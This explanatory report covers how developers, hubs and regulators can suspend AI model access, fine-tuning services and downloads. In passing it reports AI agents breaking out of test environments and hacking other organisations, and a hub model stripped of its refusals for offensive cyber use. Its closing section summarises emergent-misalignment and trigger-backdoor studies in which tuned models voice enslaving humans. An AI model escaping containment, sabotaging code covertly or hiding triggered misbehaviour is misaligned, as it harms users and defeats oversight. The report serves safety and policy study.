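# Suspending AI fine-tuning services, API access and model downloads

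## The ways people reach an AI model, and which of them can be closed

Suspending access to an AI model means stopping some or all of its users from reaching it while other models and services keep running. A developer may do this because a fault emerges after release, people are misusing the model, or a government has ordered it, or to free computers for a newer model. How much a suspension achieves depends largely on how users reach the model. Some type into a chat website, some write software that sends requests to the model over the internet, and some have downloaded the model and run it on their own machines, where its developer has no control.

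### From a request to an answer

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file that often contains billions of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts guided, describes them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone who has the file can run the model without its developer. Engineers call running a model "inference", and it means using the weights to calculate an answer to some text. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it write medical notes in one hospital's preferred format.

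Most of the leading commercial models are hosted models, which run only on the servers of the provider or a partner, so users never hold the weights. Customers' programs send requests to these models through an API (application programming interface). For example, an insurance company's program for summarising claim letters might send the provider a message containing a letter, the name of a model and a secret key that identifies the insurer's account. The provider's server checks whether the key is valid and whether the account may use that model. If so, it passes the letter to a machine that has the weights loaded, which generates the summary one word or fragment of a word at a time. Many providers also run filters over the letter and the summary to catch harmful uses. The provider then sends the summary back to the insurer's program.

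The insurer receives only the summary, so it has to send another request for the next letter. The provider can refuse that request by rejecting the key, which cuts off one customer, or by rejecting the model's name, which cuts off all of them. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of retirement dates for its Claude models, specifies that a request to a retired model returns a "404" error, the code for a missing web page. A model can have several names, and the provider has to reject all of them to close access. *Deprecations*, the equivalent page from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, lists "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as names for the same version.

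### Five channels and who controls them

| Channel | Who can close it | What a current user notices | Can the closure be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The provider | The model vanishes from the menu | Yes |
| Direct API | The provider | Requests fail until the customer names another model | Yes, while the provider keeps the weights |
| Cloud resale | The developer or the cloud company, depending on who operates the service | Requests fail, or go to a successor model | Yes, platform by platform |
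| Fine-tuning service | The provider or the cloud company | New training jobs fail; tuned models may go on working | Yes |
| Hub download | The model's author or the hub | New downloads fail; existing copies go on working | The page can return, but nobody can call back the copies |

A company that offers a model through both chat and an API can close one without closing the other. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying subscribers objected that they needed more time to move their work. OpenAI (2026) later announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and that the API would not change then. The shutdown date for one API version of GPT-4o was 23 October, so API customers could use that version for eight months after chat users lost the model.

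Closing the direct API harms customers more, because programs that rely on it may stop working, but the closure is still reversible. Anthropic, for example, has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday.

When a model is sold through a cloud provider, a second company may decide when it is retired. Anthropic operates the Claude service on Microsoft Foundry and one of the two on Google Cloud, and its retirement dates apply there. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own dates. These dates can be months apart. Databricks, a data company that resells other firms' models, lists 9 October 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired on its own platforms on 15 June. Contracts can also bind a reseller to the developer's terms. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which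 sets out the rules for Amazon Bedrock, applies OpenAI's terms to the model GPT-6.1 Sol, including an exception that lets OpenAI shorten the notice period for safety or compliance reasons. Removing a model from every cloud therefore requires knowing who operates each service and what the contract allows.

Customers may not notice when a model is closed. From 19 November 2026, Databricks redirects requests for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same price, so the customer's program keeps receiving answers, but from a different model. A model that is closed to the public may also remain open to a few customers. Bedrock's rules allow a customer to make a private arrangement with the model's developer after the end date, and OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a model running past its shutdown.

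A fine-tuning service trains new versions of a model and then runs them, and a provider can stop one without stopping the other. Once a model on Bedrock enters the "Legacy" stage that precedes its retirement, AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs on it, but customers can keep using the versions they have already tuned. OpenAI has taken the same approach to winding down its self-serve fine-tuning.

The last channel is the download hub, a site that stores model weights for others to copy. Models whose weights anyone may download are called open-weight models, and the best-known hub for them is Hugging Face. A model's author can gate the files by requiring people to identify themselves or accept conditions before they download. Under Hugging Face's *Gated models*, authors may block any user at any time without notice, even one they have already approved. The hub can also override the author and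 restrict access itself, as Hugging Face did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a text generator trained on posts from the forum 4chan.

Blocking downloads of a model does not affect copies that people already have. Hugging Face's software keeps downloaded models in a folder on the user's disk, and *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* notes that these files "are never deleted from your local directory" unless the user removes them. Cloud companies keep copies too. Exoscale, for example, needs the customer's Hugging Face credentials only while it imports a gated model, and afterwards runs the model from its own stored copy. A customer whom the model's author later blocks would therefore apparently still have a working model.

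### Why a hosted model can be withdrawn and a downloaded one cannot

A provider can stop serving a model it hosts, but it cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. One was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it on 28 April. The other was the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI cannot withdraw in this way and which is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. There are fewer separate copies than downloads, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly, but even a small fraction of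 that figure would be far too many to trace.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains that the asymmetry arises because a model is both a tool, which people can use at a distance, and information, which they can copy. Lending the tool is like giving somebody a keycard to certain rooms of a building, and the owner can cancel the card. A person who has shared information cannot take it back or be sure that the recipients will keep it to themselves. The host of a model can also correct it for everybody at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected file and hope that people switch to it.

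The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that taking a model off a hub makes copies harder to find and is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. People who already have the weights also need the resources and skill to use them, which *Beyond Release* (2025) treats as a separate question from whether the model is available. Large models need expensive hardware, and people who rent it still depend on a company that could refuse them.

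The other qualification is that a provider can withdraw a hosted model only while the weights stay on its servers. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, so the company could no longer control their release.

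### Speed, reach, evasion and substitution

Four terms help in comparing withdrawals, and a food recall illustrates all of them. *Speed* is the time from the decision to withdraw until the channel refuses requests. If a supermarket recalls a brand of peanut butter, speed is the time from the manager's decision until the tills reject the barcode. *Reach* is the share of the model's use that the withdrawal ends. If half of the peanut butter is already in people's kitchens and they keep eating it, the recall ends only half of the eating, even if the tills block every new sale.

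*Evasion* means that people whom the withdrawal should have cut off keep using the model through other accounts, resellers or copies. *Substitution* means that they switch to a different model that does the same job.

Evasion always means that the withdrawal has fallen short, but substitution may be what the provider wants, for example when users move from a faulty version to a sound one. If the worry was about what people could do with any such model, however, a rival that can do the same things defeats the purpose of the withdrawal, even if access to the original was completely closed.

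Advance warning of a removal also makes evasion easier when a model can be downloaded, because people have time to copy the files. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models depicting real people and promised uploaders a short period before removing the models. 404 Media, a technology news site, found that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, which was hosting more than 5,000 of them by July. If a model is hosted, advance warning mostly gives users time to find a replacement.

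### Emergency suspension and ordinary retirement

Most closures on the developers' lists are ordinary retirements. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones. It gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, recommends a replacement and emails customers who still use the old model on its API. A retirement succeeds if hardly anybody is still using the model when it closes, so it can be slow.

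In an emergency suspension, the provider acts because continued use of the model is itself the problem. It gives little or no notice, may have no replacement ready, and often intends to restore access. The rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 and the June 2026 recall of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic again lists as active, were both emergency suspensions. The technical step may be much the same as in a retirement, since in both cases the server starts rejecting requests that name the model. The retirement lists are therefore good evidence of what happens to a customer's requests, but because those retirements weren't urgent, they are poor evidence of how quickly a company could act under pressure.

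### Where the idea of planned withdrawal comes from

The early debate was about releasing models rather than withdrawing them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest over nine months, up to the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, while it and its partners looked for misuse and found little. Staged release let the company withhold the larger models if problems appeared, but it could not recall those already published. Withholding them would also have had limited effect, because students outside the company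 had meanwhile built and published a similar model.

Shevlane shifted the question from what information developers should publish to how they should structure access to their models. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. He also showed why withholding part of a published model fails, using the chatbot DialoGPT. Microsoft researchers had released it without the final code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could do nothing with the chatbot until they found substitute code online, which gave them all of its capabilities. A hosted service avoids this all-or-nothing choice because the developer can later remove a single capability if it proves harmful.

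In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out a plan for restricting or withdrawing a model after its release. They expect that testing before release will miss some dangers and that users will find ways to make a released model more capable. Drawing on incident response in cybersecurity, they sort the available measures into five kinds: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on its features (including fine-tuning), bans on certain uses, and shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. They recommend that companies decide beforehand what would trigger each measure and who may order it, write the measures into customers' contracts, and arrange fallbacks for those who depend on the model.

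The framework is based on analogy and invented scenarios, not trials, and it acknowledges several obstacles. A shutdown can break customers' products and drive those customers to less cautious competitors. Keeping a model available to trusted customers is also risky. In one scenario, a company considers doing so but decides against it because attackers could break into the trusted accounts. The framework also excludes open models, for which it describes the restrictions as "largely unenforceable", and advises developers to keep control over access.

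Later work has taken up the framework without settling how well it performs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes deployment corrections as one of several layers of defence, dependent on continuous logging and on thresholds set in advance. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 incident entries from three public databases, each represented by one media article, and used a language model to extract and classify the responses. Many of these responses did not adequately fit an existing catalogue of risk measures, so they added new categories, including one for corrective and restrictive actions. However, their data cover only what the press reported, and they did not check whether companies carried out the restrictions or whether the restrictions reduced harm. *AI Security Priorities*, a research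 agenda from July 2026, still lists tested playbooks as work to be done, covering when to freeze fine-tuning, revoke API access or return to an earlier version of a model.

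## Who may order a withdrawal, and how much notice is owed

The power to withdraw a model can come from a provider's contracts, the licence attached to a file, the rules of a download hub, or public law. A provider can usually stop offering a hosted model whenever it chooses, subject to what it has promised its customers. People with a legal objection to an open-weight model often have no control over the files.

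For example, someone might download an image generator that its developer published under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and fine-tune it to turn ordinary photographs of women into realistic nudes. They might then upload the modified model to Hugging Face from a pseudonymous account, again under Apache 2.0.

### A provider's promises to its customers

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for specialised variants, such as versions adapted for coding, and previews may get as little as two weeks. These periods apply unless "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", in which case the company promises only "as much notice as reasonably possible". Because it sets no minimum for such cases, it could withdraw a dangerous model without warning and without breaking its promise.

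OpenAI has stayed close to these notice periods or exceeded them in ordinary retirements. On 11 June 2026 it announced that it would shut down the first version of GPT-5 on 11 December, and it has given at least three months' notice for every preview whose retirement it has announced since April 2025. No model on its list has been shut down with less than twelve weeks' notice in that time, so the list contains no example of OpenAI using the safety exception. Notice protects only customers who already use a service. When OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, organisations that had never used it lost the option the same day.

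Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days is about a third of OpenAI's standard period. A hospital that needs four months to test a replacement model could finish within OpenAI's standard period but not within Anthropic's minimum. A government can override a company's timetable, as the United States did in June 2026 with the export control directive that led to the recall of Claude Fable 5.

Providers have a separate power to cut off individual customers. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's version in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. OpenAI may suspend a user for breaking its terms, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that suspension is necessary to prevent harm. It promises only to try to give advance notice.

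None of these terms helps with the nude generator, which would still be on Hugging Face even if the original developer closed its own API.

### What a licence lets a developer take back

The Apache 2.0 licence, which is the copyright holder's permission to copy and use the work, leaves a developer very little legal control over a downloaded file. It gives each recipient a copyright licence that is "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable", and it does not limit what people may use the work for. The uploader therefore did not break its terms by teaching the generator to make nudes. The developer could publish the next version under stricter terms, but everyone who has this version would keep their rights to it.

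Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes the work on to include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. If the uploader skipped these steps, the developer might be able to send the hub a copyright complaint, although the uploader could fix the problem by adding the missing text. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, because a training program, not a person, produces them.

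Some model licences let the licensor end or restrict use of a model after it has been downloaded. Under Meta's licence for its Llama 3 language models, Meta may end the agreement with a user who breaches it, and that user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence of the first Stable Diffusion models, forbids a list of harmful uses and lets the licensor restrict such use "remotely or otherwise".

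If the image generator had carried a licence like these, its developer would probably have had grounds to object. But the user would still have to delete the files voluntarily or be forced to by a court, which would first need to know who the user is. Ending the uploader's licence also might not end the licences of other people who had downloaded the files and broken no terms themselves.

A hub may remove a model for violating somebody else's terms. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder of Hugging Face removed a singing model of Xi partly because making models for "political purposes" violated the terms of separate underlying software.

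### What a hub may remove

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove content it has a concern about "at any time, at our sole discretion", even without a breach of licence. It may also suspend an account with or without notice, so it owes an uploader no warning. As of October 2026, ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* shows no version newer than these September 2022 terms.

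The same terms make it hard for an uploader to undo a release. Anyone who makes a repository (a project's page and files) public gives every other user an irrevocable licence to use and redistribute the contents through the site. When an account closes, Hugging Face tries to delete its repositories within 90 days but leaves copies that other users have made. If the person behind the nude generator closed the account, any copies in other people's repositories would stay up until Hugging Face or their owners removed them.

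Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, bans sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. This wording fits a picture better than it fits a model that can generate one. However, another clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, allows the company to moderate other content "in response to evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning", with consent as a core value. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company explained that consent covers how people's "identities and expressions are represented". A model built to undress people in images without their consent plainly conflicts with that principle, so Hugging Face would have good grounds for removing it.

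After reviewing a report, staff may remove the content, ask the uploader to change it, lower its ranking, label it as not suitable for all audiences or suspend the account. ConductAtlas found no deadline for resolving complaints about suspensions and no set notice period for them, so the company can act within minutes.

The rules are harder to apply to a model that has both harmful and legitimate uses. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into computer systems or generate malicious code, but a model may be able to do these things without having been designed for them. The code-sharing site GitHub faces the same problem. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans tools designed for making sexual images of people without their consent, and staff consider how a project is configured and marketed when they apply it. Under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, GitHub assumes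 good intentions in security research but may restrict dual-use material in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

Marketing may also have mattered in a recent removal from Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October the company took down a derivative of the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Its name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning that its maker had removed the mechanism that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Similar models stayed up, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed this one. If the name was the reason, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a less explicit name.

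Copyright complaints follow a more formal procedure. Hugging Face first checks that a complaint meets the legal requirements, then disables the content and tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice. According to ConductAtlas, the complainant then has 14 US business days to take legal action to keep the content disabled. US law requires a counter-notice to include the sender's name and address, so an anonymous uploader may prefer to let the removal stand.

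### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an explicit power to request the recall of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The official text of *Article 93* allows it to ask a model's provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Under the EU AI Act's definitions for AI systems, a withdrawal stops further supply, whereas a recall aims to get back or disable what customers already have. The provider of a hosted model can do both, but the provider of an open-weight model can only withdraw it.

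The Commission may demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level. The clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, though in practice the Commission would probably evaluate a model first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls recall the most extreme measure available. Although the clause uses the word "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

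Article 93 sets no deadline. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A recital of the Act (reproduced on the legal website Springlex) also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's rules on product supervision. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. A routine order would therefore take at least two weeks, even if the Commission had finished its preparation.

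The Commission's power to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Its record so far consists of questions:

- On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- On 11 September a Commission spokesman said publicly that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported.
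- In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations.
- By early December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. Formal investigations might open that month or in January.

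Four months without a recall is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a dangerous model that is already on sale. The summer's incidents happened during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers them because it exempts research. Staffing may be a more lasting constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market.

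Article 93 would do little against the nude generator. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Fine-tuning on a home computer uses a tiny fraction of that. If the original generator counts as a general-purpose model, the Commission could in principle ask its developer to withdraw it, but the derivative would remain online.

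### Laws on illegal content

A newer ban in the AI Act comes closer to the example. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Act has prohibited AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, it applies both to those who put a system on the market and to people who use one for this purpose.

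The main doubt is whether a file of weights counts as a "system". The Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. A "nudifier" app built on the derivative would clearly fall under the ban, but the bare download might not. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, also argues that lawmakers rushed the ban through by the wrong procedure, and points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal within the EU.

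Finding the uploader would also be difficult, so a complainant would do better to approach the hub. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required any company that hosts other people's material to let the public report illegal content electronically, under a procedure called notice and action. The notice must explain why the content is illegal and exactly where it is. If the illegality is clear from the notice, the host is treated as knowing about the content and may become liable unless it acts "expeditiously". The Act does not specify how many hours or days that allows.

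The host must also give the uploader reasons for a removal if it has their contact details, and ConductAtlas quotes Hugging Face's commitment to take part in out-of-court settlement if a user disputes its decision. More importantly, notice and action covers only content that is illegal under EU or national law. A complainant could cite the new ban to report the nude generator, but removing a model that is dangerous but lawful depends on the hub's own policy. Complainants should also choose their route carefully, because the ordinary report button described in Hugging Face's *Moderation* opens a public discussion, which could alert people who want to copy the files before they disappear.

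The United States sets a much stricter deadline for images. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms that host users' content have 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent once the person it depicts makes a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. These duties took effect in May 2026 and cover realistic AI-generated images. If the uploader had illustrated the derivative's page with a fake nude of a real woman, and Hugging Face counts as a covered platform, she could have the picture removed within 48 hours. The Act does not cover the models that make such images, so it would not require Hugging Face to remove the model that made the picture.

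## Suspending a fine-tuning service, and what that would stop

A provider worried about altered versions of a hosted model can close its fine-tuning service without withdrawing the model. OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service in stages since May 2026, for commercial reasons. Its timetable is a useful guide to which parts of such a service can close separately, but in an emergency they would need to close in a different order and much faster.

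### How hosted fine-tuning works

Suppose the insurance company that summarises claim letters through an API wants every summary in its own layout. Its staff write ideal summaries of some old letters and save each letter with its summary as one line of a text file. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 for the best results. The insurer then uploads the file to the provider's servers.

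The provider then screens the file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If such content exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. OpenAI also rejects files in which too many examples break its usage policies. Its check may be stricter than its public moderation tool. In a forum post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer complained that OpenAI had refused a file in which the public tool had flagged nothing.

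If the file passes, the insurer starts a training job by naming the base model (the model it wants to alter), the file and a training method. The provider's machines work through the examples several times, adjusting the weights to bring the model's summaries closer to the ideal ones. This can take minutes or hours. In a sample record that OpenAI publishes, a job that made ten passes through ten short examples finished about 15 minutes after the customer created it. The base model can itself be a fine-tuned model.

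OpenAI and Microsoft both run a second screen after training. OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and checks for the same four kinds of harm it looked for in the training file. Microsoft records only whether the model may be deployed, so an investigator who wanted to know which models had narrowly passed would probably have to test them again.

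The provider stores the tuned model and gives the insurer its name but not its weights. At OpenAI the name begins with "ft:", followed by the name of the base model. OpenAI also keeps checkpoints, which are the versions of the model saved after each of the last three passes. Each checkpoint has its own name and customers can use it like any other model, so a single job may leave several working models.

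To use its tuned model, the insurer replaces the old model name in its requests with the new one. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI promised to keep testing tuned models automatically and to monitor how customers used them. It can do both only because the models never leave its servers.

### Four switches

A provider can interrupt this process at four points, and each works like a separate switch.

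The new-customer switch blocks organisations that have not used the service before. It is the least disruptive of the four because those organisations have not yet built anything that depends on the service, but it does not stop a current customer from misusing it. Its effect also depends on who counts as a current customer. When Microsoft closes a model to new customers, it decides this by subscription, the account under which a company buys its cloud services. Only a subscription that has already run that exact version of the model keeps access, so a new subscription at the same company is blocked.

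The new-job switch blocks every new training request, whether from a long-standing customer or a new one, so turning it on makes the new-customer switch redundant.

Refusing new jobs does not stop those already running, so the provider also needs a way to halt them. The basic mechanism exists, since Google Cloud lets customers cancel a job with one command. Pausing a job would be less reliable, because Microsoft's pause function, introduced in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025), leaves a usable checkpoint of the partly trained model. A provider that wants to prevent any use of the result must therefore cancel the job and withhold its checkpoints.

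Finally, the serving switch blocks requests that name a tuned model. It is the only one of the four switches that takes access away from people who already have a tuned model. Closing the first three stages, however quickly, leaves existing tuned models available.

| Switch | What the provider refuses | OpenAI's wind-down | What an emergency would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customers | Jobs from organisations new to the service | 7 May 2026, and inactive customers on 2 July | Nothing separate, if new jobs stop for everyone |
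| New jobs | All new training requests | 6 January 2027 | Immediate refusal |
| Running jobs | Further training and release of the result | No cancellation announced | Cancellation before the jobs finish |
| Serving | Requests that name a tuned model | When the base model shuts down | Immediate refusal for suspect models, then tests of the others |

### OpenAI's wind-down

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning and immediately closed the service to new organisations. Eight weeks later, it cut off organisations that had not sent a request to a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers may create jobs until 6 January 2027. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that OpenAI will add no new models or features to the service in the meantime.

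The 60-day rule would have been easy to get round. The period ran from 3 May to 2 July, starting four days before the announcement. Read literally, the rule would have let a customer that had forgotten about an old tuned model keep access to it by sending it one request after hearing the news. This hardly matters in a commercial wind-down, where the aim is to stop supporting a service that few people use. A provider that wanted to keep out somebody dangerous would need a rule that was harder for that person to satisfy.

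Models that customers have already trained will last longer. According to the email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI will turn off a tuned model only "once the underlying base model is deprecated". This wording confused some customers because OpenAI normally calls a model deprecated once it announces a shutdown date, while the model is still running. A participant in another forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, took "deprecated" in the email to mean shut down. OpenAI's schedule for GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fast model, fits this reading. OpenAI plans to remove its fine-tuned versions on 23 October 2026 and suggests GPT-5 nano as a replacement, although customers can't fine-tune GPT-5 nano through OpenAI's public service.

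In the email, which Sawers quotes, OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors. It said customers could now get the results they wanted more cheaply and quickly by writing better prompts, so fewer needed fine-tuning. The insurer, for example, could describe its layout in each request and include two or three sample summaries. None of OpenAI's stated reasons concerned misuse.

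Others in the industry gave similar explanations. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant quoted by Sawers, considers fine-tuning effective but too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. According to Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, a few specialised companies train models more than ever, while most companies have stopped trying. Some customers suspected that OpenAI wanted its computers for other work. One participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that the service might return when the company had spare computing power. None of these explanations suggests that OpenAI considered the service too dangerous to keep open.

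### What an emergency would change

Suppose a provider discovers that a fault in its screening has, for several weeks, let customers train models that the second screen should have blocked. Following OpenAI's timetable would be almost useless, because every existing customer could keep exploiting the fault for months, and the faulty models would stay in service until their base model retired.

The provider should begin by refusing new jobs from everyone. Its servers already check each request before they start a job, so this change could probably take effect within minutes, and OpenAI's safety exception to its notice periods would allow it. The provider should then decide quickly whether to cancel running jobs. If a small job takes 15 minutes, some jobs will finish if the provider spends an hour deciding.

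Stopping the models that customers have already trained is harder, because most of them are probably harmless and some are part of working products. OpenAI reported in an older post that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. A provider of that size could shut down every tuned model quickly, perhaps just by rejecting all model names that begin with "ft:", but this would also break many programs that have nothing to do with the fault.

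The provider could instead block only the models that finished training while the fault existed, retest them, and restore those that pass. It would have to include their checkpoints and any models that customers had built on top of them. On Microsoft's service, it would also have to look for duplicates, because customers can copy a tuned model to other regions and subscriptions, as Muralidharan explains. It could start with the models that receive the most requests, since a tuned model does no harm while nobody uses it.

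The provider could also keep customers' programs running by answering their requests with the base model. This would suit the insurer reasonably well if somebody checked the summaries, which would arrive in the wrong layout. Doing this without telling the customer would be risky, because a program written for one format may misread an answer in another, and the company might not notice until it had sent the wrong figures to its clients.

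The same decision has to apply to every company that fine-tunes the model. Microsoft will let existing customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027, three months after OpenAI itself stops, and will serve the resulting models until 14 October 2027. Retiring a base model on Microsoft's service also doesn't switch off the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from its standard service on 31 March 2026, but plans to serve fine-tuned versions until 1 October 2027. Someone who ordered the withdrawal of GPT-4o and checked only the base model could easily miss the fine-tuned versions still running.

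Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early if it finds a security or compliance problem. That right would cover the case, but only Microsoft can use it, so OpenAI would need either a contract that obliges Microsoft to do so or Microsoft's quick agreement.

### How narrow training can change a whole model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) concludes from tests of 150 tuned versions of two models. Training on one narrow task can also make a model behave badly on subjects the training didn't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

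Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for the main experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code containing a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples did not discuss violence, politics or what AI should do to people.

The team then asked the tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and used another model to grade the answers. About 20% were misaligned. In some, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a user who was just bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. However, the researchers had selected the eight questions, and the rate was about 6% on a larger set that they fixed in advance. The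 20% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would see this behaviour.

Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so programming examples in general did not cause the misalignment. A model trained on flawed code that the user had explicitly requested for a computer security lesson did not become misaligned either. That code was just as bad, but the assistant was not deceiving anyone. The most likely explanation is that training on covert sabotage strengthens a more general tendency to act against the user, while training on the same code for an honest purpose does not.

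The team also trained models to write flawed code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. About half of these models' answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the marker was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. A provider that tested such a model without knowing the marker would have found almost nothing wrong.

Later work has reproduced the effect in other models and with other training material:

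- Betley and colleagues found it in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though at a lower rate of about 5%. A version of their study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.
- Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained open-weight models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent, which makes it unlikely that the training had simply broken the models. The effect appeared even in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.
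- Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), working mainly at OpenAI, also produced it with incorrect advice in several fields. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they report that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

The training file looked ordinary, which is the most important detail for anyone deciding whether to suspend a service. A filter for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm would not be expected to stop 6,000 examples of careless-looking code. A customer could even cause the problem by accident, for instance by training on many old programs full of mistakes, although the experiments used far more consistently bad data than most companies would have.

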